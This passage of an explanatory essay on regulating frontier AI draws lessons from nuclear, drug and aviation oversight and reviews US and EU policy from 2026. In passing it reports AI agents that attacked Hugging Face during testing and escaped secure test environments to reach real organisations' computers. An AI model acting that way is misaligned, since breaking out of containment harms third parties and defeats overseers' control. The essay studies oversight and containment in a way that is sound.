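| Licensing | Partly, through the applicant's evidence and the regulator's own tests | Yes, by refusal | Yes for the licensed step, but not for work that comes earlier |
| Inspection | Yes, including what the company left out of its reports | Only with a power to order changes | Yes, if inspectors come often enough |
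| Emergency power | No; it depends on somebody's warning | Yes | Only if the warning comes in time |

The table leaves out two of the five tests, whether regulators understand what they see and whether they judge independently, because no legal power can satisfy them. Understanding depends on the staff regulators can hire, and independence depends on who pays them, who can dismiss them and where they hope to work next.

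### Inspectors posted at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every commercial reactor in the country and can order a plant to shut down immediately. It began posting inspectors permanently at plants in the late 1970s, and extended this to every operating site after the accident at Three Mile Island.

Plant owners must give these resident inspectors the same immediate access as employees, and staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Inspectors normally have to leave a plant after seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch. Nuclear companies pay most of the Commission's budget through fees, but unlike the factories in Gujarat, they can't choose or replace their inspectors.

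Even so, the system nearly failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001 the Commission's staff suspected that nozzles in the lids of some reactors had cracked, and drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year for a check. The owner asked for more time, and the Commission let the plant run until mid-February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid, leaving only a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the reactor's coolant.

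The inspectors at the plant had not recognised the corrosion, although acid deposits had been building up for years. The Commission's inspector general later concluded that officials had let the owner delay the shutdown largely to spare it the cost of closing early. The Commission had access to the plant and the power to close it, but it did not understand the plant's condition well enough or act independently enough of the owner.

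### Approval of medicines before sale

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company may sell it in the United States. The company needs permission to test the medicine on people, and then usually runs trials on larger and larger groups. FDA doctors and statisticians examine the results, often reanalysing the original data. The burden of proof is on the company, so the FDA does not approve a medicine if there is too little evidence to tell whether it is safe.

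The law was weaker in 1960, when a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. It required evidence of safety but not of effectiveness, and an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the evidence inadequate and asked for more. By the end of 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but few in the United States.

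Some American babies were among them because the company had given the drug to about 20,000 patients as an experiment, which required no approval. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that medicines work and put human trials under the FDA's supervision. A rule for AI that applies only once a company releases a model has the same gap, because it doesn't cover harm during testing, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

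Trials before approval can't reveal every danger. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If it affects one in 10,000, the chance is only 26%, and doctors might dismiss a single case as a coincidence. The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports after approval and can have a medicine withdrawn, which works because a bad medicine harms people one at a time.

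### Delegation to Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees, who know the aircraft better than any official does, do much of the checking. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion. The FAA has also long delegated this work, and American airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash.

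The FAA delegated too much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. By November 2016 it had handed over 79 of the 91 certification plans. In a company survey that year, 39% of the responding employees who worked on the FAA's behalf said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing had added software that pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. During development Boeing made this software much more powerful, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know about the change.

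In October 2018 a faulty reading from one sensor made the flight-control software push a Boeing 737 MAX into the sea off Indonesia. An analysis by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA could have grounded the MAX in November, but it warned pilots and let the planes fly while Boeing rewrote the software. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China and the European Union had done so.

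Congress later restricted the FAA's delegation of approval for new safety-critical features. The FAA has become quicker to act. When a panel blew out of a MAX in January 2024, the agency grounded 171 aircraft the next day. It then let the planes return after checks but capped Boeing's production, a milder response than closing the factory.

### Capture and the shortage of experts

Economists call a regulator captured when it serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. This claim is too sweeping for the FDA, which has refused many potentially profitable products, but it helps explain why the officials regulating Davis-Besse worried about the owner's money without being bribed.

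Lack of expertise can have the same result. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did work the agency had delegated. An official in that position has to rely on the company to explain its own design. The problem is likely to be worse in AI, because most federal employees can't earn much more than $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies pay some researchers millions.

Companies can help pay for more experts without choosing them. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the median time to approve a standard new medicine fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The fees give the industry some influence, because Congress has to renew them every five years and the FDA negotiates the terms with the companies first.

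Politicians can also threaten a regulator's independence. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five members, who said the president had given no cause. Regulators who fear dismissal may be too lenient with the government's friends or too hard on its opponents.

### A randomised test of inspections

Inspectors usually go where something has already gone wrong, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with others could make it look as if inspections cause injuries. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson avoided this problem by studying inspections that California's workplace safety agency had assigned at random in dangerous industries. They compared 409 workplaces that the agency inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones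 that it could have chosen but didn't.

Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others. The cost of injuries (medical care and compensation for lost wages) fell by 26%, or about $355,000 per inspection over five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, sales, credit ratings or a company's chance of survival.

This is strong evidence that ordinary inspections can prevent ordinary injuries at a cost employers can bear. The records didn't show what employers spent on repairs and equipment, so the full cost is unknown, and a study of this size could miss a small loss of jobs. The inspectors had settled standards to enforce and could fine employers who broke them. An inspector at an AI company would have far fewer agreed standards to enforce, and there would be too few catastrophes for a similar experiment to measure whether inspections prevent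 them.

### What caution costs

Regulators who prevent harm may also hold back something that saves lives. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman examined what happened after Congress tightened the rules on medicines in 1962. Companies introduced about 40 new medicines a year before the change and about 16 a year afterwards. He found little sign that the later medicines were better, and argued that doctors had already been quick to drop medicines that didn't work. He estimated that the law's cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on all the medicines they bought.

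He also pointed out that officials who want to avoid blame will be too cautious, which is the opposite of capture. If an official approves a medicine that kills people, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings. The families of people who die because a medicine was delayed rarely know that it would have saved them.

Critics replied that new medicines had become scarcer in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain and found that the number of new medicines per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. By that comparison, American regulation caused only part of the fall. Peltzman's faith in doctors also looks doubtful. The FDA reviewed medicines that had come onto the market between 1938 and 1962 and judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, though doctors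 may have prescribed some of these only rarely.

The best support for Peltzman's worry about delay is *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008). It estimated that faster approval after 1992 saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients lost at most 56,000 years to medicines later withdrawn for safety reasons. Delay evidently does kill people, but the FDA became faster mainly by hiring more reviewers, while the legal standard for approval stayed much the same.

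AI could also save lives, for example by helping to discover medicines, so delaying a model can do similar harm. But the worst outcome is different, because a regulator cannot undo a catastrophe by withdrawing the model that caused it.

### Whether a month's delay is worth it

Suppose a regulator could require a month of tests before the release of an AI model, and the delay would cost society $2 billion in lost benefits. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $5 billion. Tests that would catch the danger 60% of the time would save $3 billion on average, so they would be worth the delay. If the chance of disaster were only 1 in 2,000, the tests would save $1.5 billion on average, which is less than the delay would cost.

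| Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Harm the tests prevent | Net benefit of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $50 billion | $30 billion | $28 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,500 | $3.3 billion | $2 billion | Nothing |
| 1 in 2,000 | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion | A loss of $0.5 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50 million | $30 million | A loss of nearly $2 billion |

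Two sensible people could easily disagree about whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. A hundred releases in a row would pass without disaster about 90% of the time if the chance were 1 in 1,000 for every model, and about 95% of the time if it were 1 in 2,000. The regulator would therefore learn almost nothing from a hundred safe releases about which figure was right.

The regulator has more control over the other numbers. At a probability of 1 in 2,000, the tests would be worth the wait if they took three weeks instead of a month, because the delay would then cost about $1.4 billion. Testing the model during training could remove most of the delay, and would also catch dangers that arise before release. People on both sides of the argument about probability therefore have good reason to support spending on faster and better tests.

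### The American testing framework

No American law requires a developer to get a licence before releasing an AI model. In an executive order signed in June 2026, President Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Just Security, a journal of law and national security, notes that the order states that it creates no mandatory licence, and that the president would have needed an existing law or a new act of Congress to create one.

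Within days, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used another power, export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models. According to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute at New York University, the government had banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export, even inside the United States. A company that can't check every user's nationality can obey such a ban only by shutting everybody out. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, 19 days later.

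OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. The company objected that this should not "become the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that it approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

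The administration finished its testing framework in early August. It asks only makers of closed models with the most advanced hacking abilities to submit them for review, according to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. Submission is voluntary, but industry executives said it would be risky to skip the review. The exemption for American open models is hard to reconcile with the danger of irreversible harm, because anyone can download an open model and nobody can recall the copies, whereas a developer can switch off a closed one. Weaker open models may not need a review, but the exemption applies to American open models whatever their abilities.

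*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". That seems right about the incentives, because a company that has watched the government withdraw a rival's product will not feel free to refuse a test. But a real licensing system would also give the company published criteria, a deadline and a right to appeal.

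### Secrecy and selective use

The government has not published the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it was still secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration reached an agreement that month with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for the documents, but later declined to produce the main ones. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

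Some secrecy is sensible, because developers could train their models on published test questions and attackers could exploit detailed results. Neither reason justifies hiding who must submit a model, how long the review may take or what a company can do if it disagrees. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes results on "institutional faith" without evidence they can verify, and the same argument could apply to the government's tests.

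Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the government treats companies alike. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the withdrawal of Anthropic's models part of "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggested that the administration wanted to hurt a company it had been feuding with over military uses of AI. Anthropic itself supports letting the government block unsafe releases. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that an administration could use its power over a company's revenue to extract concessions, including on what models may output.

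The restriction on GPT-5.6 suggests that Anthropic was not the only target. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from it that the government was not singling Anthropic out. But a government can pressure several companies and still do so unfairly. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the result as case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

Defenders of the June order can reply that Congress had provided no emergency power, so officials had to use a law written for something else or do nothing. If the models really were dangerous, 19 days without them was a minor loss. Outsiders can't judge whether they were dangerous without the government's evidence, and officials could use a power that nobody can check to retaliate as easily as to prevent disasters.

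### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has older and clearer powers to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

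Unlike the testing framework, the FTC can make a company answer questions under oath. But it can't require approval before a release, and it generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act unless the company has also broken a specific rule. Its usual remedy is an order about future conduct, with fines if the company disobeys. It does not appear to have brought a case against either developer.

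### The FRONTIER Act

Several members of Congress want to replace these improvised powers with a law. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of duties, each of which includes the duties of the tiers below it.

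| Developer | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with an independent audit every year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Give a licensed verifier continuing access to unredacted records |

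The bill counts any "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, whether or not it injures anyone, so the bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, which California officials decided was not reportable.

A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full written finding, and could renew the 90-day order only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in court. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $10 million a day for each violation.

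These rules would address much of the criticism of the June withdrawal. Each order would need a stated reason, an end date and conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. Such an order would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model for imminent catastrophic risk. However, an administration could use export controls again if it gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a rival country.

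Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), companies would hire their own verifiers, much as in the old system in Gujarat, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license those verifiers. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its clients' models proved inadequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. A lenient verifier could therefore lose its whole business if the Under Secretary found out.

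Verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The example of the month's delay involves the same calculation, and the same probability is unknown. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised a related problem with OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, whose evaluations and audits rely on methods "that do not yet exist".

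The new office might also lack the people to do this work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, says the bill authorises no funding, gives no special power to hire experts and allows hardly any fees, yet requires major regulations within 180 days. The post suggests making more use of the Commerce Department's existing AI centre. The bill would also let the Under Secretary raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them, so some dangerous models could fall outside the law if developers learn to build them with less computing power.

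LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed the bill in September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before this session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Other proposals in Congress

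Senators have discussed a simpler rule, under which developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain releases, subject to challenge in federal court (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions. An official could enforce this duty before anyone was hurt, unlike the duty of care in a negligence suit.

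*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) names John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar as the negotiators and reports that they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The senators do not appear to have published a bill since.

On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, outlined a stricter plan, which is not yet a bill. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would write safety standards, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. This would amount to a licence that depends on the auditor's approval. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and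 Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists agents escaping from secure tests among the risks the standards must address.

A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so (Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The other proposals mostly assume that a company would be able to carry out an order to stop.

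### Whether federal law should override state law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. Its summary names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as targets. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against deception, and their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal rules.

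The case for one national law is that a company releases the same model everywhere. If fifty states defined a reportable incident differently, safety staff would lose testing time to paperwork. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors want to avoid such a patchwork. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to Cantwell from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework will help only if it replaces state rules.

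Opponents fear that Congress will replace working laws with weak ones. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. States can also try different rules and learn from the results (CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, 2026).

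The FRONTIER Act overrides fewer laws than the earlier draft, so this objection is weaker against it. But large developers would have a year after the bill became law to publish their federal safety frameworks. Unless the states' rules stayed in force until then, the country would temporarily have less oversight than it has now.

### The European Union's powers

The European Union already has the kind of law that Congress is debating. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

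The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission had not announced them by that date.

The companies have a serious legal defence, because the AI Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in which agents escaped. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, however. The agents did reach real organisations' computers, but their developers never meant them to, and the law was written with planned trials in mind. If the companies are right, the Commission can withdraw a model from sale but can do little while the developer is still testing it.
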